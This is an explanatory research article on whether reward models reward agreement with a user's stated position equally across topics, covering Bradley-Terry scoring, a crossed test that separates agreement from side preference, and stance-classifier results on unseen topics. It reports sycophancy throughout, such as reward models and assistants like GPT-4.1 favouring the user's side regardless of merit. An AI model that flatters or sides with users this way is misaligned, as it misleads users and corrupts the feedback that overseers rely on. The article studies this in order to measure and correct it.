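# Whether reward models judge agreement with user positions in a topic-independent way

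## What it would mean to judge agreement independently of topic

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train AI assistants. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more frequent. The scores stand in for human judgements of quality, so they can pick up biases in those judgements. One such bias is a preference for agreement, which means an answer that takes the user's side of an argument may score higher than an equally good answer that takes the other side.

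A reward model that favors agreement with the user may have learned to do so in general, in which case it would reward agreement on nuclear energy, on the minimum wage and on subjects that never came up in its training. Or it may have learned to reward agreement separately on particular contested issues. Anyone who wants to measure or correct this tendency needs to know which it is, because a handful of topics is enough to study a general tendency, whereas separate ones have to be found issue by issue.

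### From comparisons to scores, and from scores to an assistant

Reward models learn from preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label on each pair for the answer that a rater preferred. The raters are typically crowd-workers, though Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, note that newer methods also take judgements from AI systems. (They call the result a preference model, which is another name for the same thing.)

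The usual way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Each answer has a hidden strength r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in strength:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Developers build the reward model by taking a language model, usually one that already follows instructions, and adding a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. The model scores the chosen and rejected answers in each pair of the data, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is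 about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 2.13 if it trails by 2.

This loss doesn't refer to topics or agreement. The label covers the whole answer, and the model learns whichever features help predict it. If agreeing answers win more often than their other merits explain, rewarding agreement lowers the loss, but so might rewarding certain phrases that happen to come from the popular side of one debate. The training pairs may not distinguish between the two.

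The loss also depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to that prompt.

The scores are then used in the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard three-stage form Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions, then train the reward model, then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of that adjustment: an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β·r), where β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. A simpler way to use the scores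 is best-of-N, where the developer draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, for instance by direct preference optimisation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method still contains an implicit reward, so the question about agreement still applies.

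Under this formula, the same bonus for agreement can produce very unequal rates of agreement in conversation, depending on how settled the assistant already was on each topic. This limits how much one can learn about reward models by watching assistants. Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the agreeing one scores 0.6 higher, and that β is 1. The odds of the agreeing answer grow by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. An assistant that used to agree half the time will now agree about 65% of the time. One that used to agree 2% of the time, because it was nearly certain of the other answer, will now agree just under 4% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove the general version, in which the size of the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the rate of agreement before training.

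### Agreement and sycophancy

A topic is an issue on which people take sides, such as nuclear energy or the minimum wage. A stance is the side that a text takes on a topic: for, against or neither. The user position is the stance or belief that the user states or implies in the prompt. Implied positions are common. Shapira and colleagues, who use "stance" for what the user believes, give the example of someone who asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. The question clearly implies an opinion without stating it.

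An answer agrees with the user when its stance matches the user's position. Shapira and colleagues define a quantity A, from 0 to 1, as how strongly an answer endorses the position in the prompt, regardless of whether that position is true or decent.

Sycophancy is narrower than agreement. It means agreeing with or flattering the user when truth or sound judgement does not warrant it. Researchers define it differently, which affects what their results can show. Sharma and colleagues apply the word to any model that seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim is false, as when the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the assistant answers 5. It treats echoing a correct claim as just agreement, and compliments as a separate behaviour. Blank and colleagues count only conversations in which an assistant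 answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer under pressure from the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a loss of independent judgement, with or without a factual error, so warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify. The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper in 2024.

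Definitions of sycophancy that require a false claim can't be applied to most political topics, because questions such as what the minimum wage should be have no agreed correct answer. Comparing a model's answers to different versions of a prompt can still work for these topics. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, argue that calling an answer sycophantic is a causal claim that the model would have answered the same content differently had the user leaned the other way. They therefore ask the model each question once with a nudge towards an answer and once with a nudge away from it, then take the logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the model gives that answer. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, use a similar comparison because an agreeing answer, on its own, may simply express a sincere judgement. Their grader compares the original answer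 with fresh answers to a version of the prompt that omits the user's opinion.

Even a clear shift towards the user's view does not prove a fault. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's stated view may itself be valid evidence, and it is rational to move towards evidence. For example, a user who mentions that the local bridge is closed this morning probably knows. Bhalla and Gligorić guard against this by varying only the direction of the nudge and its confidence, from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain", without adding facts or arguments. This seems the right control for a contested topic such as nuclear energy, where a stranger's confidence is very weak evidence.

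### Recognition and weight

A reward model could treat agreement independently of topic in two respects, recognition and weight. Recognition is independent of topic if the model distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers equally well on every topic. Weight is independent of topic if, when the model can distinguish them, agreement adds the same amount to the score on every topic. A model might meet one condition without the other.

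Most reward models identify agreement and assign it a value inside one network, with no visible boundary between the two steps. The reward that Gaebler and colleagues constructed separates them. A language model grades each answer on 89 criteria, including sycophancy, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. The weight on sycophancy is the same for all prompts, so if the reward treats sycophancy differently on gun control and taxation, the difference can only come from the grader.

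An outside observer of an ordinary reward model sees only the combined effect of how well the model recognizes agreement and how much weight it gives to agreement. In a hypothetical case, the model has an internal signal for agreement that is right with probability q and moves the score up or down by w, so its average effect on the score is w(2q − 1). If w is 0.5 on every topic, the effect is 0.45 where the signal is right 95% of the time and 0.15 where it is right 65% of the time. An auditor who saw this threefold difference might conclude that the model gives agreement less weight on the second topic, although the weight is the same and the model just misreads which side many of the answers are on. Rewriting the answers to make their side unmistakable would help tell the two explanations apart. If the effect on the second topic rose to match the first, poor recognition was the cause. The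 rewriting needs care, because a phrase like "I agree" may itself raise the score.

If a reward model gives agreement the same weight on every topic, a measurement or repair made on some topics will hold on others. This predictability is useful, but equal weight isn't good in itself. A reward model that adds a large bonus for agreement on every topic is perfectly topic-independent, and it rewards flattering every user about everything.

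Agreeing with a user who is right is also not a fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which tests reward models on questions with known answers, therefore counts separately how often a user's suggestion makes a reward model abandon an answer it had ranked correctly and how often a suggestion helps where the model had been wrong. A correction that lowered both numbers would prevent some errors but also remove some of the help that suggestions provide.

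### The crossed test

Comparing how strongly a reward model favors agreement on different topics requires separating its agreement preference from its side preference. The agreement preference is the extra score an answer gets for sharing the user's position, whichever side that is. The side preference is the extra score an answer gets for taking one particular side, whatever the user thinks. A reward model with a side preference for nuclear energy will seem to reward agreement whenever the user is pro-nuclear.

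A crossed test can separate them. The version that follows is an illustration and not a published method. Pick one topic and write two answers, one for and one against. Write two prompts that ask the same question, one from a user who is for and one from a user who is against. Score both answers under both prompts. Let u be +1 for the for-user and −1 for the against-user, let s be +1 for the for-answer and −1 for the against-answer, and write the score as

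r = m + b·s + c·u + a·u·s

Here m is the average of the four scores and b is the side preference. The term c captures any tendency of both answers to score higher under one user's prompt. It cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which are the only comparisons Bradley-Terry training makes. The product u·s is +1 when the answer and user are on the same side and −1 otherwise, so a is the agreement preference. Since s and u·s are each either −1 or +1, agreeing instead of disagreeing adds 2a to the score, and being for instead of against adds 2b.

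Suppose that the four scores for one topic come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | For-answer | Against-answer | Gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-user | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
| Against-user | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Then a = (2.0 − 0.6 − 1.4 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.3, and b = (2.0 − 0.6 + 1.4 − 1.2) / 4 = 0.4. The average m is 1.3 and c is zero.

A tester who tried only for-users would find a gap of 1.4 in favour of agreeing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons, so the tester would report that the reward model strongly favours agreement. A tester who tried only against-users would find a gap of −0.2, or a win rate of 45%, and would report a slight penalty for agreement. Each gap combines the preference for agreement with the preference for one side. Averaging the two gaps cancels the side preference and leaves 0.6, which is 2a.

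On a second topic with a = 0.3 and b = −0.4, and everything else equal, the for-user's two scores become 1.2 and 1.4, and the against-user's become 0.6 and 2.0. The gaps swap, to −0.2 for the for-user and 1.4 for the against-user. Someone who tested only for-users would see gaps of 1.4 on the first topic and −0.2 on the second, and would wrongly conclude that the preference for agreement depends heavily on topic, when a is 0.3 on both. Testing only for-users can also make different preferences for agreement look the same, because a topic with a = 0.7 and b = 0 and a topic with a = 0 and b = 0.7 both show a gap of 1.4.

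In general, the gain from agreeing with user u is 2(a + b·u), which is positive for both users only when a exceeds |b|. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias of human raters as "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate" and add that it can favour agreement on prompts with opposing stances on one topic. In the notation of the crossed test, that happens when a exceeds |b|. The worked example fails this condition even though its preference for agreement is real, so a search for topics on which agreement is favoured for both users will miss some topics where that preference exists.

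*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) reports the closest published test, though it tested an assistant (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) rather than a reward model. On each of 25 topics, the user stated one side and, in separate trials, the other. The assistant agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which a one-sided test would have recorded as sycophancy, but it disagreed about as often with the reverse claim, so the result is nearly all side preference. On cats and dogs, it agreed with users on both sides. Buchan scores each topic by the lower of its two agreement rates. This score behaves more like a − |b| than like a, so it would rank two topics with the same agreement preference differently if the assistant had a favourite side on one of them.

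Reward models are in one way easier to test than assistants, because the tester supplies the answers. The same text can stand word for word under both users, provided it never addresses the user directly. If the for-answer happens to be longer or better written, the advantage turns up under both prompts and lands in b, leaving a untouched. This makes b the more fragile estimate. What looks like a side preference may be a difference in prose, and only several pairs of answers by different hands would show it. (On a question of fact, a large b may be just what one wants: a good reward model scores a round Earth above a flat one whoever is asking.)

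The prompts need similarly careful control, and Christian and Mazor (2026) give a strict example in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote up 60 disputes, each from both parties' points of view, and included both accounts in every prompt. For each dispute, they made two versions that differed only in which party was labeled "me". They ran each version with the accounts in both orders, for 240 prompts in all.

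The equation has four unknowns, so it always fits the four scores exactly, and the basic test cannot show whether it describes them well. Adding a neutral user provides a check. For this user, u = 0 and the equation predicts that the for-answer leads by 2b. On the first topic that is 0.8, midway between its lead of 1.4 under the for-user and 0.2 under the against-user. If the actual lead were 1.3, the for-user's opinion would shift it by only 0.1 and the against-user's by 1.1. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral user alongside an agreeing and a disagreeing one in its tests of 13 assistants on 38 topics.

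The weight a is topic-independent to the extent that it stays the same from topic to topic, which its average cannot show. A reward model with a = 0.6 on half its topics and zero on the rest has the same mean as one with a = 0.3 on every topic. Christian and Mazor found such variation in the assistant GPT-4.1, which favoured the user's side on average but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. A test of topic-independence would compare how much a varies across topics with how much it varies across rewordings of a single topic, which measures the noise. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for reward models over a wide range of topics, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

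Stance classifiers are models trained to label the side a text takes on a topic. They have the same recognition problem as reward models, and researchers have for years tested them on topics absent from their training data. Any correction that penalises agreement also needs such a classifier to detect that agreement.

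## How stance classifiers perform on unseen topics

Researchers usually test stance classifiers on unseen topics with the UKP corpus, which Christian Stab and colleagues published in 2018. It contains 25,492 sentences from 400 internet texts, ranging from essays to news, on eight topics: abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalization, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Annotators labelled each sentence as an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or no argument. A sentence counted as an argument only if it gave evidence or reasoning, so one that merely called nuclear power wonderful would be labelled "no argument". The task is therefore narrower than judging agreement with a reward model, since an answer can agree with a user without giving any reason.

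In the standard test, researchers split each topic's sentences into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. They train the classifier on seven topics, choose its settings using those topics' development sentences, and score it on the eighth topic's test sentences. They do this eight times, holding out a different topic each time.

The score is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, precision P is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of sentences with that label that the classifier identifies. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 values for the three labels. Averaging over labels stops a classifier from scoring well just by always giving the most common label. A classifier that always answers "no argument" is right on about 56% of the UKP test sentences, but its macro F1 is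 only 0.24.

### Averages and single topics

In 2019, Nils Reimers and colleagues reported much higher scores on this test after further training BERT, an early pretrained language model, on the UKP labels. The smaller version (BERT-base) scored 0.613 and the larger one 0.633, compared with 0.424 for an older kind of neural network. Reuver, Verberne and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) and largely confirmed the result. Their BERT-base averaged 0.617 over ten runs. In half of its runs, the larger version labelled every sentence of one held-out topic "no argument", and the topic differed from run to run. They also trained a much simpler classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) that uses only which words a sentence contains, weighted by rarity. It scored 0.517.

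Reimers and colleagues reported only the average over topics. The first two columns of figures below give Reuver and colleagues' results for each held-out topic. The other two come from *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining* (2021), in which Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard ran the same test with another BERT-based classifier, then trained a version on all eight topics for comparison.

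| Topic | SVM, topic held out | BERT-base, topic held out | Second BERT classifier, topic held out | Second BERT classifier, topic included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.473 | 0.571 |
| Cloning | 0.585 | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| Death penalty | 0.482 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Gun control | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.593 | 0.611 |
| Marijuana legalization | 0.323 | 0.607 | 0.703 | 0.724 |
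| Minimum wage | 0.615 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.716 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.598 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| School uniforms | 0.576 | 0.678 | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.517 | 0.617 | 0.642 | 0.665 |

BERT-base scores 0.16 higher on cloning than on gun control, a larger gap than its average lead of 0.10 over the word-count model. That lead falls to 0.07 when marijuana legalization is excluded, and on gun control alone it is close to zero.

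In the last two columns, including a topic in training raises its score by at most about 0.02 on seven of the eight topics, and by almost 0.10 on abortion. Most of the spread between topics therefore has little to do with whether the classifier trained on them. The death penalty and gun control, for example, are hard to classify even with their own training data. The version trained on all topics is a single run and has a separate output layer for each topic, so small differences mean little. *TACAM* (Fromm, Faerman and Seidl, 2019) also reports a modest average loss, from 0.69 with the topic in training to 0.64 without it.

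Part of the difficulty may lie in the labels. Experts and crowd-workers agreed most on school uniforms, with a kappa of 0.889 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1), and least on the death penalty, with 0.576. A classifier can hardly be consistent on topics where its labelers disagreed. Reuver and colleagues compared how many training examples are removed when each topic is held out, and showed that the amount of training data does not explain the differences in performance between topics. An auditor who finds that a reward model is poor at detecting agreement on the death penalty therefore cannot assume that more death-penalty data would fix the problem.

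The three-label score also overstates how well the classifiers can judge whether an answer agrees with a user, which depends on the two labels that take a side. F1 for "no argument" is about 0.80 on every topic, which implies that BERT-base averages only about 0.53 on the other two labels, and about 0.40 on abortion.

### Why a classifier picks the wrong side

On abortion, BERT-base labelled only 33% of the supporting arguments correctly and 44% as opposing. Excluding the supporting arguments it labelled "no argument", it chose the right side 43% of the time, which is below chance. On the minimum wage, it labelled 60% of the arguments on either side correctly and showed no noticeable tendency to mistake one side for the other. If the agreement signal of the hypothetical reward model described earlier were right only 43% of the time, its average effect, w(2q − 1), would be negative, and the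 model would slightly favour disagreement on these sentences despite giving agreement a positive weight.

Reuver and colleagues read through BERT's errors on abortion, gun control and the death penalty, the three topics where it most often confused the sides. Versions of the argument that innocent people will die appear in all three debates. The argument usually supports gun control, because supporters expect gun control to prevent the deaths, but it opposes abortion, because opponents hold that abortion causes them. To label such a sentence, a reader must see that it treats the deaths as bad and know whether the topic would cause or prevent them, which the sentence often doesn't state. One sentence warned that mentally ill patients may be executed, and BERT labelled it as an argument for the death penalty.

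BERT also mislabelled some texts that praise or attack something narrower than the topic. One sentence said that the death rate rose when mass shooters used high-capacity magazines. This criticism of the magazines supports gun control, but BERT labelled it as against. BERT labelled another sentence, which explained why gun enthusiasts value large ammunition feeders, as for gun control, although its praise for the feeders implies opposition.

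A small formula covers both cases (it is an illustration and does not come from the paper). Let v be +1 if the text speaks well of the thing it discusses and −1 if it speaks badly of it. Let k be +1 if the topic would bring about more of that thing and −1 if it would bring about less. The stance of the text is then

s = v · k

For the sentence about magazines, v = −1 and k = −1, so s = +1 and the text supports gun control. For a sentence deploring the deaths of unborn children, v = −1 and k = +1, so s = −1 and the text opposes abortion. The words that express v, such as "harm" and "benefit", are much the same in every debate, but k depends on the debate. A classifier trained on nuclear energy can get k for gun control only from examples about gun control or from general knowledge.

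Many arguments discuss something related to a topic without explicitly mentioning the topic itself. In *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018) found 61 such arguments in a sample of those their classifier had missed.

Reward models have one advantage over some of these classifiers, because their input normally includes the topic as part of the prompt. Fromm and colleagues tested how much this helps by training BERT with and without the name of the topic beside each sentence. With all three labels, the name raised the larger BERT's average score on unseen topics from 0.61 to 0.64, but its score on abortion only from 0.53 to 0.54. On the simpler task of telling arguments from other sentences, the average rose from 0.73 to 0.80 and the score on abortion from 0.62 to 0.79. Naming the topic seems to have helped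 the classifier find arguments about abortion without helping it tell which side they were on.

### Words that give the answer away

A classifier without the relevant background knowledge can still score fairly well if certain words happen to occur with certain labels. Such a word, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Jakobsen and colleagues looked for shortcuts with LIME, a method for finding which words in a sentence determine a classifier's output. LIME makes many altered copies of the sentence, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the changes. The linear model's coefficients show how much each word affected the output.

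They summed these weights for each held-out topic and categorized the 20 highest-weighted words by hand. Across the topics, 62.5% were topic words, such as "reactors" for nuclear energy or "clothing" for school uniforms. Words that mark an argument on any subject, such as "if" and "because", were much rarer. For gun control, none made the top 20, while "guns", "criminals" and "background" ranked high. The SVM in the study by Reuver and colleagues shows a cruder version of this pattern. Its strongest predictors that a sentence contained no argument included the name "robert" and the name of an anti-abortion website.

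Jakobsen and colleagues then trained a classifier without most of these words, blanking out every noun, verb and adjective except 67 that occurred in all eight debates. On unseen UKP topics, this restricted classifier scored 0.501, far below the full classifier's 0.642. But it did better than the full classifier on more distant material, where the task was reduced to telling arguments from other sentences. It scored 0.670 against 0.656 on Wikipedia sentences covering 50 topics, and 0.569 against 0.504 on online debates about vaccination. The vocabulary that had helped on unseen UKP topics therefore lowered scores on the more distant material, presumably because the eight UKP debates resemble one another.

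Neither classifier did well on the distant material. A third classifier, which had also trained on that material, reached 0.813 and 0.856, so removing the shortcuts left most of the problem unsolved. Earlier work had recommended training on several related tasks at once to counter shortcuts, but this did not reliably make classifiers give more weight to argument words.

Based on these findings, Jakobsen and colleagues recommend testing on more distant topics or reporting the worst score over all pairs of training and test topics. In an average over eight similar debates, a good result on cloning can offset a bad one on abortion, and the average is a poor guide to how the classifier would do on a different kind of debate. Even in their standard test, the score on the worst topic was 0.473, compared with an average of 0.642.

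The score on the worst topic also has drawbacks, because it rests on fewer sentences and may come from a topic with unreliable labels. It still seems the better guide for a correction that penalises agreement, because good detection on other topics does not help a user who brings up the worst one. The evidence on shortcuts is less directly relevant to agreement. It mainly concerns how classifiers distinguish arguments from other sentences, and Jakobsen and colleagues did not count words that express a stance, such as "murder" when the topic is the death penalty, as shortcuts.

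### Asking only whether two texts agree

In same-side stance classification, a classifier receives two texts on one topic and predicts only whether they take the same side. It does not have to identify which side each text is on. Two arguments for nuclear energy count as a match, and so do two arguments against it. This is the classifier task closest to judging whether an answer agrees with a user, because if one text is the user's statement and the other is the answer, the label is the product u·s from the crossed test.

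Benno Stein and colleagues, who proposed the task, argued that it should transfer better to new topics because the classifier can compare the two texts with each other and needs less knowledge of the debate. According to the formula above, this works when both texts discuss the same thing. The product of the two stances is v₁k₁v₂k₂, and because k₁ and k₂ are then equal, their product is 1 and only v₁v₂ remains. For example, a user who calls reactors dangerous disagrees with an answer that calls them safe, whatever the topic is. If the texts discuss different things, k₁k₂ may not be 1. To recognize that a user who wants gun control agrees with an answer that condemns high-capacity magazines, the classifier still has to know how magazines relate to gun control.

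Reuver and colleagues cite an early F1 of 0.72 on an unseen topic for a version of BERT trained by Stefan Ollinger and colleagues, then the best on the task's public leaderboard. That score was too high because some material had appeared in both the training and the test data. When Körner and colleagues separated the two properly in 2021, their best result was 0.624. The 0.72 is also not comparable with the 0.617 for three labels, since guessing gives about 0.5 when there are two equally common answers.

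In *Investigating the Robustness of Modelling Decisions for Few-Shot Cross-Topic Stance Detection*, Reuver, Verberne and Fokkens (2024) compared the same-side task with ordinary for-or-against labelling. They registered their hypotheses before running the experiments, then trained versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 100 examples from each of seven stance datasets. In five of the datasets, the test topics were entirely or mostly different from the training topics.

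They had predicted that the same-side task would hold up better on new topics, and at first sight it did, with an average F1 of 0.507 against 0.433. But one of the five datasets has a third, neutral label in its ordinary form, which makes for-or-against labelling harder there, while the same-side version always has two labels. On the four datasets where both tasks have two labels the advantage disappeared, with 0.543 for same-side and 0.552 for ordinary labelling. These averages cover four designs that behaved quite differently:

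| Design (two-label datasets) | For or against | Same side |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts read together | 0.534 | 0.539 |
| Both texts read together, with inference training | 0.541 | 0.623 |
| Texts encoded separately | 0.554 | 0.468 |
| Texts encoded separately, with inference training | 0.582 | 0.543 |

"Inference training" means that the model was first trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This helps with same-side pairs, probably because a contradiction is a kind of disagreement. The design that takes both inputs together is the closest to a reward model, which processes the prompt and the answer as one text. So 0.623 is probably the most relevant figure in the table, but scores varied widely between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.157. On the UKP corpus without its "no argument" sentences, the same-side score was 0.411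 before inference training and 0.564 after it, both close to chance.

Varadarajan and colleagues reported a more promising result in 2022, scoring 0.718 on five unseen topics with few training examples. However, their task had a third label for pairs of arguments on unrelated subjects, and Reuver and colleagues warn that such a label can inflate the score. The same-side task requires a classifier to know one less thing about a topic, but current evidence suggests that it does not make the judgement independent of topic.

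### Learning the dataset

All these tests hold out a topic. In *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) held out whole datasets, each with its own sources, writing style and labelling rules. They concluded, in the paper's subtitle, that the best models "learn datasets, not arguments". The task was to tell arguments from other sentences, regardless of which side the arguments took. From 52 papers with datasets, they selected 17 English datasets and drew 1,700 sentences from each, half of them arguments. They trained four models on each dataset and tested each trained model on all 17. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, the smaller DistilBERT, and WRAP, which had received extra training meant to bring out the structure of arguments.

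The best model for each dataset averaged a macro F1 of 0.79 on test sentences from the dataset it was trained on. In tests on other datasets, 97% of scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, the level of guessing.

To find out what the models relied on, Feger and colleagues removed about half of each sentence by deleting function words, punctuation, and linking words such as "because" and "therefore". One example shrinks to "increase routes people transport easily". A model that recognizes arguments by their structure should do much worse on such fragments. Across all pairs of datasets, however, the scores of BERT and DistilBERT fell by at most 0.02, RoBERTa's did not fall, and only WRAP's fell noticeably, by 0.05. On the UKP corpus, the best score dropped from 0.79 to 0.78. The exception was a dataset whose creators had labelled arguments by five linking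 words and phrases, including "so" and "but", where the best score fell from 0.96 to 0.59.

The subtitle is somewhat stronger than these results support. The 17 datasets define an argument in different ways, so a model that correctly applies one definition will score lower under another, and Feger and colleagues acknowledge that this also limits transfer. The deletion test is better evidence because it also works within a single dataset. But some of the surviving words are still relevant. "Easily", for example, suggests that the writer is praising something, and a human reader might also guess from such fragments that someone is making an argument.

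The four models averaged between 0.63 and 0.66 when trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 when trained on one dataset at a time. With UKP as the unseen dataset, they scored between 0.67 and 0.70. Deleting the linking words lowered the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by about 0.03, more than it did after single-dataset training, which suggests that these two models had learned to use the linking words a little. The combined training sets were both 16 times larger and more varied, so the experiment does not show which difference improved the scores.

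Extending these findings to reward models is an inference, because the study did not involve training one. A developer could hold out some topics from a preference dataset and find that a reward model scores agreement the same way on them. That would test the model on new topics, but with the same raters and style of answer, both of which could differ in another dataset.

### Large language models

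Today's reward models typically start from language models much larger than BERT. Researchers usually test these models on stance zero-shot, with an instruction but no labelled examples. Topics are "unseen" in a weaker sense here, because a large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about abortion and gun control. That text may include many of the UKP sentences, which come from public web pages. The model has therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn which side talks about magazines, something BERT had not learned.

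*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on UKP sentences with four differently worded prompts. GPT-5.2 labelled 78.0% of the sentences correctly, with an F1 of 0.773, without any UKP training examples. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached 77.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B reached 72.5%. Taking the majority of gpt-oss-120b's answers across the four prompts raised its accuracy to 82.1%.

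Performance still varies between topics, but less than it used to. For GPT-5.2, the standard error over the eight topics is 1.1 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points. The same calculation gives about 2 points for gpt-oss-120b and 5 for Llama 3.3 70B. BERT-base's scores in the table above have a standard deviation of about 7 points. This comparison is rough because it sets accuracy against macro F1, but it suggests that the spread is at most half as large for the better models. Pietroń and colleagues note that some of their datasets remained systematically harder than others, and suggest poor labels and bias in the models as possible causes.

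The most common mistake is now labelling a neutral sentence as an argument, which distorts a judgement of agreement less than confusing the two sides does. On Args.me, a collection from debate websites in which every text is an argument with an explicit thesis, GPT-5.2 chose the right side 91.9% of the time. In the formula for the hypothetical reward model, q = 0.919 would preserve about 84% of the full effect of agreement. The models still had trouble with implied criticism and with matching an argument to a specific claim, and their answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

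Small differences between studies are unreliable for the same reason. An earlier paper with almost the same title, *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), reported 84.3% on UKP for GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5.2. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at this task, and a difference in set-up more likely explains the result.

Stance is harder to classify on topics that a model has read little about. *MSME* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model background information and has it classify stance in several stages. The system scored an F1 of 85.1 out of 100 on posts about well-known politicians but 68.5 on Weibo-SD, a dataset about recent events. The paper attributes the difference partly to background knowledge, since the model had probably learned the older political material in training, whereas the recent events required outside information.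 The recent events were also more complicated and the posts more rhetorical, so novelty may not be the only cause.

Stance seems even harder to classify in conversations, where reward models score replies. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) reports a best macro F1 of 43.81 out of 100 on unseen targets. Targets phrased as full claims were harder than noun phrases, and a user's position is more often a claim. GPT-3.5 labelled 54% of neutral texts correctly but only 28% of favourable ones. The paper suggests that pretraining or safety training may have pushed the model towards neutral answers. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, two of the models tested, were already dated in 2025, so current models may well do better. However, *SICI* (2026), which studies what makes a text difficult for language models to label, still describes stance detection on unseen targets as challenging.

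These results are fairly direct evidence about a reward that uses a language model as its grader, like the one Gaebler and colleagues built. Such a grader should usually recognize which side an answer takes in a familiar debate, and will probably make more mistakes on recent events and on positions that the user only implies. The results are weaker evidence about an ordinary reward model. It may start from a language model that could label the stance correctly if asked, but its training does not require it to identify the stance when words typical of one debate predict the raters' choices well enough.

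## Whether more training topics help more than more examples

When Feger and colleagues trained classifiers on 16 datasets at once, scores on unseen data rose, but the training set had grown in both size and variety. To tell which helps, researchers have to vary the number of topics while keeping the number of examples fixed. Labelling the UKP corpus cost $2,774, so the answer matters to developers with a fixed budget, who must choose between covering more topics and collecting more sentences on each one.

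### Five topics against 120

Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022), in *Diversity Over Size*, built a corpus for this comparison. They followed the UKP corpus's labelling rules and sentence collection method, but covered 150 topics with 144 sentences each. The topics include fracking, Brexit, daylight saving time and whaling, and none is a UKP topic. They used 120 topics for training, 10 for choosing settings and 20 for testing, which gave 17,280 training sentences.

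From the UKP corpus, they took five topics for training and cut them down to the same total of 17,280 sentences. They used a sixth topic to choose settings and the last two, the minimum wage and school uniforms, for testing. The UKP classifier therefore trained on about 3,456 sentences per topic, and the other classifier on 144. Both started from ERNIE 2.0, a language model about the size of BERT-base. The scores are macro F1, averaged over the best three of six runs, as measured on the development sentences.

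| Training data | Minimum wage | School uniforms | Both UKP test topics | 20 test topics of the new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 UKP topics | 0.6777 | 0.7149 | 0.6980 | 0.6292 |
| 120 new topics | 0.7058 | 0.7406 | 0.7243 | 0.6585 |

Training on 120 topics raised macro F1 by 0.026 on the UKP topics and 0.029 on the new ones. The UKP result is more convincing because a classifier trained on UKP sentences should have an advantage on other sentences from the same corpus, yet it scored lower than the classifier trained on 120 topics. On the new corpus, the 120-topic classifier had that advantage.

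Some of the gain may come from training topics that closely resemble the test topics. The 150 topics include labor unions and unemployment insurance, which are close to the minimum wage, and homework, boarding school and year-round school, which are close to school uniforms. Most of these were probably in the training set, which contained 120 of the 150. The other UKP topics have nothing to do with wages or schools. A broad collection is more likely to include something similar to a new topic, but this is a different benefit from learning to judge stance on any subject.

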